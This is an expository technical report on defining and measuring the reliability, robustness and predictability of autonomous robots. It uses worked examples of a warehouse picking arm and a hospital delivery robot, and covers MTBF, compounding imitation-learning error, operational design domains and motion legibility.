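# Reliability, robustness and predictability of autonomous robots: definitions and measurement

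## What do reliability, robustness and predictability mean for a robot?

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, selects its own actions and carries them out without a person directing each step. Autonomous robots include wheeled and legged mobile robots, manipulators (robot arms), humanoids and driverless vehicles. Industrial robots have traditionally worked inside fenced cells, on parts that arrive in the same place every time, so an engineer can list nearly everything the robot will encounter. Nobody can make such a list for a warehouse, a hospital corridor or a street. Engineers call these places unstructured environments because no one has arranged them for the robot, and their objects, people and conditions vary in ways the robot does not control.

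Whether people can put a robot to work depends largely on its reliability, robustness and predictability. Reliability is the probability of continuous correct service over a stated time, under stated conditions. Robustness is correct service in adverse situations caused by an uncertain environment. Predictability is how well an observer, or the robot's own software, can forecast what the robot will do or whether it will succeed. In everyday speech, people use the three words interchangeably, and specialists also differ in how they use them.

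Much of the vocabulary comes from computing. According to *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016), the real-time community, the secure-computing community and others each used words such as "fault" and "failure" in their own way until Jean-Claude Laprie proposed a common model in the early 1990s. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) later gave that model its fullest form. Its definitions are broad enough to cover anything from a single logic gate to a network with human operators, so they also fit a robot.

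### A picking robot

To compare the definitions, this section uses a hypothetical warehouse robot arm that moves items from a bin into customers' boxes. Each pick is a trial, meaning one attempt at a task from a set starting state, scored by a stated criterion. A pick succeeds if the right item is undamaged in the right box when the arm withdraws. The arm attempts 400 picks in a shift with eight hours of operating time, or 50 an hour. Of these, 98% succeed, so about eight fail per shift, or about one an hour.

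If a robot succeeds at 98% of its picks and the picks fail independently, its chance of completing a 400-pick shift without a failure is 0.98 to the power of 400, or about 0.0003, which is roughly one shift in 3,200. The success rate does not show which picks fail, whether anybody notices, how long recovery takes, or what would happen if a supplier changed its packaging.

### From fault to error to failure

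Avižienis and colleagues call service correct when it implements the system's function, which is what the system's makers intend it to do. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal or external state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

Suppose the picking robot lifts items by suction, and its controller infers from a pressure sensor whether the cup has sealed against the item. The sensor sticks at the reading for a good seal. This fault is dormant as long as every grasp seals, because the stuck reading is still correct. When a crumpled bag lets air in and the cup comes up empty, the fault becomes active and causes an error in the controller's memory, which now records an item in the gripper. The arm swings across and releases nothing, and the software marks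 the order as complete. The failure is that the box goes out one item short.

The same sequence can occur in a single electronic component. *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025), which uses the same definitions, describes an AND gate with one input stuck at 0. The defect has no effect until both inputs should be 1. The gate's output is then wrong, but the system fails only if the wrong output changes its decision.

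An error therefore need not lead to a failure. According to Avižienis and colleagues, redundancy can prevent the failure, whether the redundancy is intended or accidental. For example, a scale under the customer's box would detect that the box had not become heavier. The system's own behaviour can also prevent it, since the software may never use the faulty part of its state, or may overwrite it first. If the controller clears its record of the gripper before it closes the order, the false entry disappears. Fault-tolerance mechanisms act after an error occurs, to keep it from causing a failure.

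The three labels also depend on where one draws the system's boundary. The sensor's maker would call the stuck reading a failure, because the sensor no longer delivers its service, while the robot's maker would call it a fault inside the robot. The robot's own failure, the short box, is an external fault for the parcel company downstream. Two engineers can label the same event differently and both be right, provided each states which system they mean.

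Not every field accepts the chain from fault to error to failure. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) contrasts the security engineer Anderson, who uses it, with the safety engineer Leveson, for whom failures are only one kind of fault. Leveson's faults also include events such as a power cut, in which the equipment itself has not broken down. Safety engineers and software engineers may therefore be counting different things when they count faults.

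Deciding what counts as a failure also takes judgement. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against a system's intended function, not its written specification, because the specification may be wrong. A robot that places a glass jar in a box and a tin on top of it may meet its specification and still deliver broken glass. People recognise this fault in the specification only after the event. Failures, they write, "can be subjective and disputable". This difficulty matters more for a robot outside its cell than for a computer memory, because the robot's makers cannot write a specification that covers every case.

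Failures also differ in kind, which a count of failures does not show. If the picking robot stops and lights a warning lamp, it has halted its service and signalled the failure, and a worker can clear it in a minute. If the robot sends out a box with items missing, the content of its service is wrong, and nobody is alerted until a customer complains.

Dependability is the umbrella term. In the original definition it is the ability to deliver service on which users can justifiably rely. Since every real system fails at times, Avižienis and colleagues add a second definition that gives a criterion: a system is dependable if its failures are no more frequent and no more severe than is acceptable. Eight failed picks a shift may pass that test in a warehouse, and eight dropped patients would not pass it in a hospital. The concept has several attributes:

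- availability, or readiness for correct service
- reliability, or continuity of correct service
- safety, or the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment
- integrity, or the absence of improper alterations to the system
- maintainability, or the ability to undergo modifications and repairs

These can pull against one another. A delivery robot that halts at every shadow is safe and delivers very little.

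### Reliability and availability as numbers

Measuring these attributes requires specifying the time over which they hold. *Dependability of Autonomous Mobile Systems* (Rüdiger, Wagner and Badreddin, 2008) uses the common engineering definitions. Reliability is the probability that the system operates correctly throughout the interval from 0 to t, in a specified environment, given that it worked at time 0. Availability is the probability that it is operational at time t. A robot that breaks down briefly during a shift and recovers has not operated correctly throughout, but it can still be available for nearly the whole shift.

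The simplest model of reliability has a constant failure rate, which engineers write as λ. If the robot has worked until now, the chance that it fails in the next short interval dt is λ·dt, however long it has already run. Divide a period t into n equal slices. The robot survives each slice with probability 1 − λt/n, and it survives all of them with that number raised to the power n, which approaches exp(−λt) as the slices shrink. The average time to the next failure under this model is 1/λ. That average is the mean time between failures, or MTBF, which one estimates by dividing the operating time by the number of failures. Hence

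R(t) = exp(−t / MTBF).

With eight failed picks in eight operating hours, the picking robot has an MTBF of one hour. The probability of an hour without a failed pick is exp(−1), or 37%. For the whole shift it is exp(−8), or about 0.0003, which agrees with the figure from counting picks one by one. Under this model, a robot with an MTBF of 1,000 hours has only a 37% chance of running that long without a failure, contrary to a common misreading of MTBF, and half of all runs end before about 690 hours.

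A robot's measured reliability depends heavily on what counts as a failure, so a reliability figure without that definition is close to meaningless. Suppose the robot detects seven of its eight failed picks and succeeds at a second attempt, while the eighth needs a worker. An intervention is an occasion on which a person must act before the robot can continue. If only interventions count as failures, the same robot's MTBF over the same shift rises to eight hours, and the chance of a shift without a failure rises from 0.03% to 37%.

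Availability brings in the time to recover. Over many cycles of work and repair, the robot works for one MTBF and then stands idle for one mean time to repair, so its long-run availability is

A = MTBF / (MTBF + mean time to repair).

The formula holds when MTBF counts operating time only, as it does here. If every failed pick stops the picking robot for three minutes, the robot is available for 60 minutes out of 63, or 95% of the time. If it needs a worker only once in eight hours, and the worker takes three minutes, availability is 99.4%.

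Rüdiger, Wagner and Badreddin (2007) argued in *Behavior Based Description of Dependability* that reliability requirements are redundant for autonomous mobile robots. They kept only safety, availability and maintainability, on the ground that such a robot can tolerate a short interruption as long as it meets its deadline. That may suit a robot that cleans floors, but it is a poor general rule because availability alone does not show how likely a robot is to finish a task without interruption. A robot that fails every hour and recovers in 36 seconds has an availability of 99%. A robot that fails every 100 hours and then stands idle for an hour has the same availability. If a task must run for two hours without a break, such as assisting in an operation, the first robot has a 14% chance of finishing and the second a 98% chance, assuming constant failure rates.

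The constant rate is often a poor assumption. It is reasonable when failures come from many unrelated causes, worn parts are replaced at different times and the work stays much the same from day to day. In their 2008 chapter, Rüdiger and colleagues give the counterexample of a light bulb, which fails mostly when someone switches it on, so the number of starts matters more than the number of hours. Robots also have moments when failure is more likely, such as powering up or docking with a charger. In mechanical parts, production defects show early and wear shows late. Avižienis and colleagues also describe "software aging", in which leaked memory, unreleased file locks and accumulated rounding errors gradually degrade a program that nobody restarts.

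The most serious objection for a robot in an unstructured environment is that failures depend on the situations it meets, not on elapsed time. Suppose the picking robot never fails on cartons but drops one transparent bag in five, and a shift brings 360 cartons and 40 bags. On average it still fails eight times in 400 picks, so its success rate is still 98%. But if all the bags arrive in the last hour, it works for seven hours without a failure and then fails about eight times in one hour. The exponential formula would give those seven failure-free hours a probability of about 0.0009. The formula leaves out the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the situations a system meets in use. If that distribution changes, the MTBF from last month's log is no longer a reliable guide to how often the robot will fail.

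### Robustness and fault tolerance

Lussier, Chatila and colleagues (2004), in *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, tried to connect this computing vocabulary with the language of robotics. Roboticists had taken up the word "robustness" because their machines worked in open environments, where conditions varied widely from one run to the next. The word was vague: the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, had recorded seventeen definitions from different sciences. The Toulouse group read them all as correct service despite possibly adverse situations, and then sorted them by the situations that a system has to tolerate:

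1. Any situation, nominal or adverse. The picking robot handles ordinary cartons in good light and everything else besides.
2. Adverse situations in general, meaning all those that are not nominal.
3. Adverse situations that the specification names. The warehouse's contract might list crushed cartons, or two items stuck together.
4. Unexpected adverse situations, over and above those in the specification. A helium balloon tied to a gift box would be one.

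The second class consists of the third and fourth, which require different evidence. To test the third, a tester can crush a hundred cartons and count the successful picks. Testers can't list every unexpected situation, because listing one would make it expected, so a test of the fourth class can only sample the situations they happen to think of.

Lussier and colleagues note that robustness in this broad sense includes fault tolerance, since a fault is one kind of adverse situation. They found it more useful to separate the two by the cause of the problem. They define robustness as correct service in adverse situations that arise from an uncertain environment and that nobody has listed explicitly, such as an unexpected obstacle or a change in lighting that affects the sensors. Fault tolerance is correct service despite faults in the system's own resources, such as a flat tyre, a malfunctioning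 sensor or a software fault.

The paper says that the border is not always easy to draw in practice, especially for input and output devices, and does not resolve the difficulty. For example, sunlight through a skylight might wash out the picking robot's camera image. This looks like a matter of robustness, because the cause lies in the environment. Yet the robot's software receives a blank white picture, and a broken image chip could produce exactly the same one. A designer might also call the missing sunshade a fault in the robot.

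Avižienis and colleagues classify the case differently. They count harmful outside influences as external faults and treat robustness as dependability with respect to such faults. In their account, an external fault usually does harm only through an internal weakness, such as a program flaw that an intruder exploits or a gap in shielding that lets in physical interference. The sunlight would then be the external fault and the missing shade the internal one, and the failure needs both. This probably describes the causes more accurately, but the Toulouse split is more useful for testing because it separates experiments that change only the robot's surroundings from those that only break something in the robot.

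A workable rule for borderline cases is to check whether the problem ends when the condition passes. If the sun moves and the camera works as before, within its maker's stated limits, the episode concerns robustness. If the picture stays white, it concerns fault tolerance. The rule does not cover a camera that strong light has permanently damaged, because the environment has then caused a fault in the robot.

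### How usage conflicts

Later work on robots has not settled on these meanings. *Towards Automated Acceptance Testing for Industrial Robots* (dos Santos and Petrillo, 2021) defines robustness as the ability "to recover from errors and continue operating with reliability for a period of time", and concludes that guaranteeing robustness requires guaranteeing reliability first. The definition makes some sense for industrial robots that repeat the same task in a cage, where a change in the surroundings is seldom the problem. Outside the cage, it leaves out a robot that makes no errors when the light changes or a table is moved. Such a robot has nothing to recover from, and most roboticists would call it robust for that reason.

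Definitions of reliability also conflict. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026), a dissertation on humanoids that walk and handle objects at the same time, defines a reliable robot as one that behaves alike under similar conditions: if it succeeds, it should consistently succeed, and if it fails, it should consistently fail. The evidence fits this definition, as one humanoid approached and opened a push door 11 times in a row and a pull door 12 times in a row. But as the definition is worded, a robot that failed to open the door 12 times in a row would also be reliable, whereas its reliability would be zero in the dependability literature. The property Calvert describes is better called consistency, meaning how alike the outcomes and actions are when the same task is repeated under the same conditions. Consistency is valuable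 partly because engineers can find the cause of a failure much more easily when they can reproduce it.

Calvert uses "robustness" to cover disturbances from the environment, such as a slight push, unmodelled friction or changing daylight, which is close to how Lussier and colleagues use the term. He adds the term "resilience" for how a robot responds when a task is already going wrong. In one of his demonstrations, a person interfered while a humanoid was pulling a door open, and the robot retried five times before it got through.

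The same event can have different names under different definitions. Suppose a robot's hand slips off a door handle, the software detects the slip, and the robot tries again. Under the 2021 definition this is robustness, because the robot has recovered from an error. Calvert would call it resilience. Lussier and colleagues would call it robustness if the handle was wet, but fault tolerance if a finger motor was weak. If two makers both claim "robustness", a buyer may therefore be comparing a grip that holds on a wet handle with a routine that tries again after the grip has failed.

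Predictability has fewer competing definitions, mainly because fewer people have tried to define it. For *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*, Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022) used a Delphi panel, a group of experts surveyed in successive rounds, drawn from engineering, computer science, medicine, aerospace and defence. The panel supplied 248 concepts about trust in autonomous systems, which the researchers sorted into 33 groups. They then used the literature to write definitions for the top-ranked terms. They relate predictability to what the system will do, and they separate it from reliability because a failure can be predictable. They also define reliability by the record of past performance on a task. That comes close to the probability definition, but a record is only evidence for a probability. A robot that has made five picks without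 dropping anything has a perfect record, but its reliability is still almost unknown.

Calvert uses "predictability" more practically, to mean an operator's sense of what the robot and its surroundings will do next. He supports it by displaying the planned motion as a transparent figure on the operator's screen before the robot moves, so the operator can check the plan for collisions. This kind of predictability does not require reliability or follow from it.

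### Three separate properties

None of the three properties guarantees another. The robots in the table are invented, but each is of a familiar type.

| Robot | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Welding arm in a fenced cell that runs for months without a failure, but misses the seam if a part lies three centimetres off | Reliability | Robustness |
| Delivery robot that copes with rain, kerbs and crowds, but whose computer crashes every few hours | Robustness | Reliability |
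| Warehouse vehicle that always arrives on time, by routes that no bystander can guess | Reliability | Predictability |
| Floor cleaner that gets stuck under the same sofa every day | Predictability | Reliability |
| Arm that grasps objects in any light and any clutter, with a different motion each time | Robustness | Predictability |
| Cart that follows a painted line and stops whenever a leaf covers it | Predictability | Robustness |

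Reliability and robustness are only partly independent, because reliability always refers to stated conditions, and wider conditions require more robustness. The welding arm is reliable because its cell keeps every part in place. If its maker promised the same reliability for parts lying anywhere on a table, the arm would have to be robust. Makers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain. A fragile robot can look reliable if its domain is narrow, so a reliability figure means little unless the domain is stated with it.

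From here on, this report uses reliability as the dependability literature does, to mean the probability of continuous correct service over a stated time and under stated conditions. Of the competing definitions, only this one lets robots with different tasks and working hours be compared on the same scale, and it does not give a high score to a robot that fails every time. Consistency means similarity between repeated runs. The report follows Lussier and colleagues in using robustness for problems that come from the environment and fault tolerance for problems in the robot's own hardware and software. The boundary between the two is blurred, but they need different tests. Recovery after something has gone wrong can contribute to either, so it does not define robustness.

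Predictability differs from all of these because it depends on what an observer can know as well as on what the robot does. The picking robot that drops one transparent bag in five, or eight of the 40 in the bin, illustrates its practical value. A foreman who knows about the weakness can have a worker pack the 40 bags by hand, and the robot will complete the other 360 picks without a failure. If the same eight failures had fallen at random among the 400 items, the success rate would still have been 98%, but the foreman could not have known which items to take out of the bin.

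## Why can a robot's behaviour not be listed in advance?

Robots outside a factory cell meet combinations of tasks and constraints that nobody can fully specify beforehand, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. People therefore cannot list every situation and what the robot will do in it, so they cannot plan around every weakness. The foreman could take the transparent bags out of the bin because he already knew that the robot dropped them.

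A robot's behaviour cannot be listed in advance for four reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. There are too many possible situations to list. The robot's own actions also change which situations it meets. A learned policy has no specification that a person can read, and many robots change after their makers have tested them.

### Too many situations

Suppose a tester wants to try the picking robot under every combination of ten factors, such as the item's shape, position, weight and packaging, the lighting, and the clutter in the bin. With only five settings per factor, there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one minute per trial, trying each combination once would take about 18.6 years of nonstop testing. An eleventh factor with five settings would raise that to about 93 years. One trial per combination would still not show how often the robot succeeds in any of them.

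Real factors are also continuous. A tester who tries an item at five angles, 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, will not discover that the gripper slips between 31 and 34 degrees. Testers must also choose which factors to vary. Agia (2026) notes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that current manipulation policies are highly sensitive to lighting, the shape and position of objects, the phrasing of instructions and irrelevant features of the scene. Agia adds that designers may be unable to anticipate the resulting failures.

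The number of possible combinations of conditions does not by itself make a robot's behaviour unpredictable. An engineer who has loaded a steel beam with 10 and 20 tonnes can usually calculate how it will bend under 15, because the bending changes smoothly with the load. If a robot's performance varied as smoothly with its conditions, a few hundred well-chosen trials could be enough to predict it across millions of combinations.

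Published scores suggest that a robot's success under some conditions is a poor guide to its success under others. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three groups of tasks on LIBERO-Pro, a simulated benchmark that swaps the starting positions of objects or changes the task. With swapped positions, a policy called MolmoAct2-LIBERO succeeded in 52% of trials in one group and 27% in another. When the task changed instead, its success rates in those groups were 24% and 57%, respectively. A tester could not have predicted any one of these rates from the other three. Robustness tests therefore have to sample conditions, and a sample can miss conditions in which the robot fails.

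### Actions that change later situations

In use, a robot's actions partly determine the situations it faces, whereas the tester's grid treats situations as independent of what the robot does. If the picking arm knocks over a bottle while reaching for a carton, the next camera image shows the bottle on its side. If each action has just two possible outcomes, 20 actions from the same starting state can produce more than a million different histories.

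Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed how much this feedback can worsen the performance of a robot that learns by imitation. In imitation learning, an expert, usually a person, demonstrates a task, and a training program fits a policy that reproduces the expert's action for each observation. The standard theory of machine learning assumes that a system will be used on the same kinds of examples as it was trained on. That assumption can fail once the policy makes a mistake, because the robot may enter a state that no demonstration contained. There it is more likely to make another mistake, a problem roboticists call compounding error.

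Let a task last T steps, and let ε be the probability that the policy makes a mistake at a step when it is in a state the expert would have reached. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. In the worst case, the robot never returns to familiar states and goes wrong at every remaining step, which makes T − t + 1 mistakes in all. Adding up the possibilities for the first mistake gives

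expected mistakes ≤ εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of T. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general bound: if no step can cost more than 1, the policy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most εT². Quadratic growth really does occur in some problems, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions.

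Suppose a robot arm makes 100 decisions per task and gets one in 1,000 wrong. If its mistakes don't affect later decisions, it averages 0.1 mistakes per task. In the worst case, where one mistake makes every later decision wrong, it averages about five, or about 19 if the task is twice as long. The chance of at least one mistake in 100 decisions is about 9.5% in both cases, but the effect on later decisions determines whether that mistake leaves a grasp slightly crooked or makes the task fail.

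The extra cost grows more slowly with the length of the task if the expert can repair mistakes quickly. Ross and his co-authors use u for the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In their proof, the expert first performs the whole task. The policy then performs the first step, then the first two, and so on, until it performs all T. Each of these changes adds at most u times the probability of a mistake at that step, so the total extra cost is at most uTε. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, u stays roughly constant and the bound grows with T instead of T². With u = 3, the 100-step arm has an extra cost of at most 0.3. But ε in this second bound is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, so the policy must also have learned what to do in those states.

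Ordinary demonstrations seldom teach recovery. *RaC* (2025) and the survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) both observe that demonstrators mostly show clean successes, so the data contain few states that call for it. Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing examples. The policy runs, the expert supplies the correct action for each state the policy visited, and the training program refits the policy to all the data so far. This lowers the error rate away from the expert's path and can teach the policy how to return to it. No data can teach recovery from an irreversible error, such as when the arm has dropped a glass jar.

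Liu and colleagues used this kind of training at four real robot workstations. Average success on four tasks rose from 23.8% to 77.5%, and separate recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. The new training data also included ordinary successful runs, so the corrections do not account for the whole gain. Corrections can also teach a robot behaviour its trainers never intended, such as backing away from a good grasp. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compares policies trained on human corrections made after an error with policies trained on corrections made before one. In 120 successful runs each, the policies trained on late corrections made 214 unnecessary recovery moves, against 21 for the others.

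The quadratic bound on error can be too low for robot motors. It assumes that a policy can match the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is possible when choosing between buttons but not when setting a joint to 31.4 degrees. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. In their construction, the demonstrations do not show which of two systems the policy is controlling, and any policy that imitates the expert well will destabilise one of them.

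That result applies to simple, smooth policies, and sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem. Simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that two popular techniques also reduce it. Action chunking commits the policy to several actions at once, and diffusion policies produce actions by gradually refining random noise. In practice, compounding error may matter less than the worst cases imply. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examines how success depends on the number of actions a policy carries out before it uses a new observation. Compounding error played a significant part only with the smallest training set, of 100 demonstrations. With larger sets, it mattered less than whether the expert's actions depended only on the current state.

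### Policies that nobody can read

Engineers can read a program that they wrote by hand. If the picking robot's code makes it lift when the suction pressure falls below 60 kilopascals, a tester can find that line and test the robot at 59 and 61. Testers of ordinary software use such rules to group the inputs that the program handles in the same way, then try a few from each group, which cuts millions of cases to a manageable number.

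A neural network provides no such groups. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, and no single weight stands for a rule about bags or bottles. The nearest thing to a specification is the training data, which shows the right action in only some situations. According to Agia, the network's opacity hides whether a policy is still within the range of its training data and whether it had enough examples there to behave reliably. A change that people can barely notice may therefore make it fail. Many recent policies also draw their actions at random from a learned distribution, so even a complete list of situations would not determine what the robot does in each.

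### Robots that change after testing

A test result describes the robot as it was when tested. The robots in *Recova* were designed to change. After each round of work, the training program updated one policy for performing the task and another for recovering from failures. Meanwhile, a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, developed new recovery routines in simulation. On one task, the human intervention rate fell from 87.5% in the first round to zero in the fourth.

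This is a large improvement, but it also makes any earlier list of behaviours out of date. A robot that used to wait for help when a ring caught on a peg may now push the ring down by itself, which is useful but could injure someone whose finger is under it. Retraining can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change, because the robot uses the same weights in many situations. Evidence from before an update may therefore not apply after it.

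Robots can also change without retraining. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2019) points out that systems that adapt or reconfigure themselves add their own diversity to that of the environment. Even if the makers freeze the software, a new supplier or a rearranged warehouse can expose weaknesses that earlier tests missed.

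### Operational profiles and operational design domains

Engineers can't list every situation, but they can limit the conditions in which a robot works and estimate what it will meet there. These limits form its operational design domain. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), allows them to concern place, time, the environment or the system itself, such as its speed or the capability of its sensors. A robot's operational profile describes how often it meets each situation, so the profile can differ greatly between two customers who use the same robot within the same domain.

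Take a hypothetical delivery robot in a hospital:

| Situation | Chance of failure per trip | Share of night trips | Share of day trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 0.1% | 90% | 30% |
| Crowded corridor | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| Lift shared with people | 5% | 1% | 20% |

The overall chance of failure is the sum of each situation's chance of failure multiplied by its share of trips. This comes to 0.32% per trip at night and 2.03% by day. If trips fail independently, the same robot, with identical hardware and software, has a 73% chance of completing 100 night trips without a failure but only a 13% chance of completing 100 day trips without one. A maker who tested only at night could truthfully report a failure rate less than one-sixth of the rate day staff will see.

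The maker could also narrow the domain by banning the robot from the lift. If the other daytime trips keep their proportions, the chance of failure falls to 1.29% per trip and the chance of 100 trips without a failure rises to 27%. The robot is more reliable in its new domain, but the hospital has to find another way to make a fifth of its daytime deliveries.

Tolerances also depend on the situation. *When and How Severely* (2026) reports that using a single sensor-noise limit for a driving model in all six scenarios was stricter than necessary in four of them. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines the parameters of a driving domain with 21 driving behaviours to produce families of scenarios with pass and fail criteria. Testers can use these families to plan more systematically and see which ones they have neglected, but each family still contains a continuous range of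 cases.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 covers harm that a vehicle can cause even when none of its electrical or electronic parts has malfunctioned. For example, an emergency braking system might mistake a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brake hard on a motorway. ISO calls the circumstances that lead to the mistake a triggering condition, and the system's limited ability to recognise objects a performance insufficiency. ISO acknowledges that such weaknesses could also count as systematic faults, but they need different countermeasures from those for a broken wire.

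The standard divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers try to move scenarios from area 3 to area 2 by finding them, and from area 2 to area 1 by reducing their risk. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how this can work in simulation. A program generates layouts with features such as clutter or narrow passages and runs the robot's navigation software in them. If the software violates a safety limit in a layout that nobody had suspected, the engineers have found an area 3 scenario. It then becomes a known hazard in area 2, and moves to area 1 once they have changed the system enough to make the risk acceptable.

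The areas describe what a team knows at a given time, so they can't show how many hazards remain unknown. Developers can only estimate how likely a vehicle is to meet one. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard recommends exploring real traffic and testing fleets over long periods for this purpose. Test targets must cover the scenarios that a system can reasonably be expected to meet in its lifetime, and monitoring continues after release. Fixing a known hazard can also create an unknown one. If engineers stop the false braking by making the system ignore large flat surfaces, it may no longer brake for the back of a lorry.

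### What a formal proof covers

One could argue that engineers do not need a list, because a mathematical proof can cover every case at once. In formal verification, engineers model a controller and its surroundings mathematically, then prove that every possible behaviour of the model has a stated property, such as never hitting an obstacle.

For some properties this works well. Suppose a wheeled robot travels at speed v, takes time r to react and then brakes with a deceleration of at least b. It covers a distance of vr before the brakes act and at most v²/(2b) while they slow it down. If its scanner detects every obstacle within a distance d, the robot can't hit a stationary obstacle as long as

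vr + v²/(2b) ≤ d.

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, stops in 1.05 metres, well within the range of a 2-metre scanner. This result holds for every obstacle position and every history of earlier moves, which no number of trials could establish. It can also hold even if nobody can interpret the robot's policy. If a small separate program limits the speed and brakes in time whatever the policy commands, engineers only need to prove the result for that program, and retraining the policy does not invalidate the proof.

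The proof does not establish that its assumptions are true. On a wet floor, the robot might decelerate at only 0.5 metres per second squared, which raises its stopping distance to 2.55 metres, so it could hit an obstacle that it detected at 2 metres. A glass door may not register on the scanner at all, and a child may run into the robot's path. Each of these events breaks one of the proof's assumptions, so none of them contradicts the proof. Such gaps between the assumptions and the real world are hard to close because, as ISO notes, a vehicle perceives an incomplete, inaccurate and possibly wrong version of the real scene. Jenihhin and colleagues list a strong dependence on assumptions about uncertain, changing surroundings as a typical feature of autonomous systems.

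If engineers make the more cautious assumption that the floor is wet, the same formula permits about 1.3 metres per second, a slower speed that is safe on both surfaces. But no speed limit above zero will reliably prevent a collision with a door that the scanner cannot detect. The property itself also needs a mathematical definition. Engineers can define "no collision" using distances, but they have no comparable definition of a well-packed box, or of a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels.

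According to *Fault tolerant planning*, a paper on the planning software of autonomous robots, even advances in formal verification and intensive testing cannot guarantee that developers have removed every fault they introduced. For the wheeled robot, a proof leaves far fewer things to test, but engineers still have to measure how often the floor is more slippery than the proof assumes and how many obstacles the scanner misses, because both depend on the building and the people in it.

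## How is the predictability of a robot's behaviour measured?

A nurse has to use what she sees and what she already knows about a hospital robot to predict which way it will turn at the next junction. A proof that the robot can always stop in time does not contain that information.

Researchers use "predictability" for three different quantities and measure each from different data. The first is how well people can foresee a robot's motion, which researchers measure by showing people the start of a movement and recording their guesses about the rest. The second is how closely repeated runs agree, which they measure by running one task many times under the same conditions and comparing the logs. The third is how well a system predicts its own success, which they measure by comparing its confidence estimates with the results. A robot can score well on one measure and badly on another. For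 example, an arm that takes the same strange route every time is consistent, but it surprises people who have not watched it before.

### Predictable and legible motion

A robot arm has two bottles side by side in front of it and is about to fetch the one on the right. If its hand moves in a straight line, a person who knows the target sees the motion they expected, but a person who doesn't know it can't tell which bottle it is until the hand is almost there. If the hand first swings out to the right, the second person can guess the target almost at once, but the first sees a pointless detour.

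*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal expects, from legible motion, which lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly. The paper's models assume that people expect a robot to act efficiently, for example by taking the shortest path. Its experiments supported the models' prediction that the two properties can conflict.

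*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a formula for legibility:

legibility = ∫ P(g* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

Here g* is the true goal, P is the probability an observer assigns to that goal after seeing the path so far, and f(t) is a weight that is larger early in the movement. Suppose observers of the straight reach assign the right bottle a probability of 50% after a quarter of the movement, 60% after half, 70% after three quarters and 100% at the end. For the curved reach, the probabilities are 75%, 90%, 97% and 100%. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 at those moments, the straight reach scores 0.62 and the curved one 0.86.

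The formula relies on a model of what observers think, which may be wrong. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022) avoids the model by asking people which object the robot is moving towards. Experimenters filmed eight motions towards three coloured objects and showed each film both whole and cut off after 25%, 50% and 75% of the motion. The legibility score at each point is the share of participants who answered correctly.

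Exaggerating a robot's motion increases its legibility only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far the path could depart from what an observer would expect. Novice users read the robot's intent significantly better within that limit, but paths beyond it confused them and made them significantly less confident that they knew the goal.

Designers also have to decide what the motion should reveal. A person who meets a robot in a hallway may care more about which side it will pass on than where it is going. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) describes an experiment that compares motion that reveals the robot's destination with motion that reveals its passing side. The hypothesis is that people walk more smoothly when the path reveals the passing side. A robot could therefore score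 high on goal legibility and still lead people to step the wrong way.

Predictable motion has its own score. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, propose the average log-likelihood of a completed path:

predictability = (1/N) log p(path | g*, s),

where N is the number of steps, s is the context, and p is the probability that people's expectations give to the path when they know the goal. If they give each of ten steps a probability of 0.8, the score is the natural logarithm of 0.8, or about −0.22. If one of the ten is a lunge to which they gave a probability of 0.01, the score falls to −0.66. But in a path of 1,000 steps, the same lunge changes the score only from −0.223 to −0.228. Pagliarani and colleagues accordingly want evaluators to report rare and extreme behaviour as well, because one unexplained lunge may matter more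 than many normal trials.

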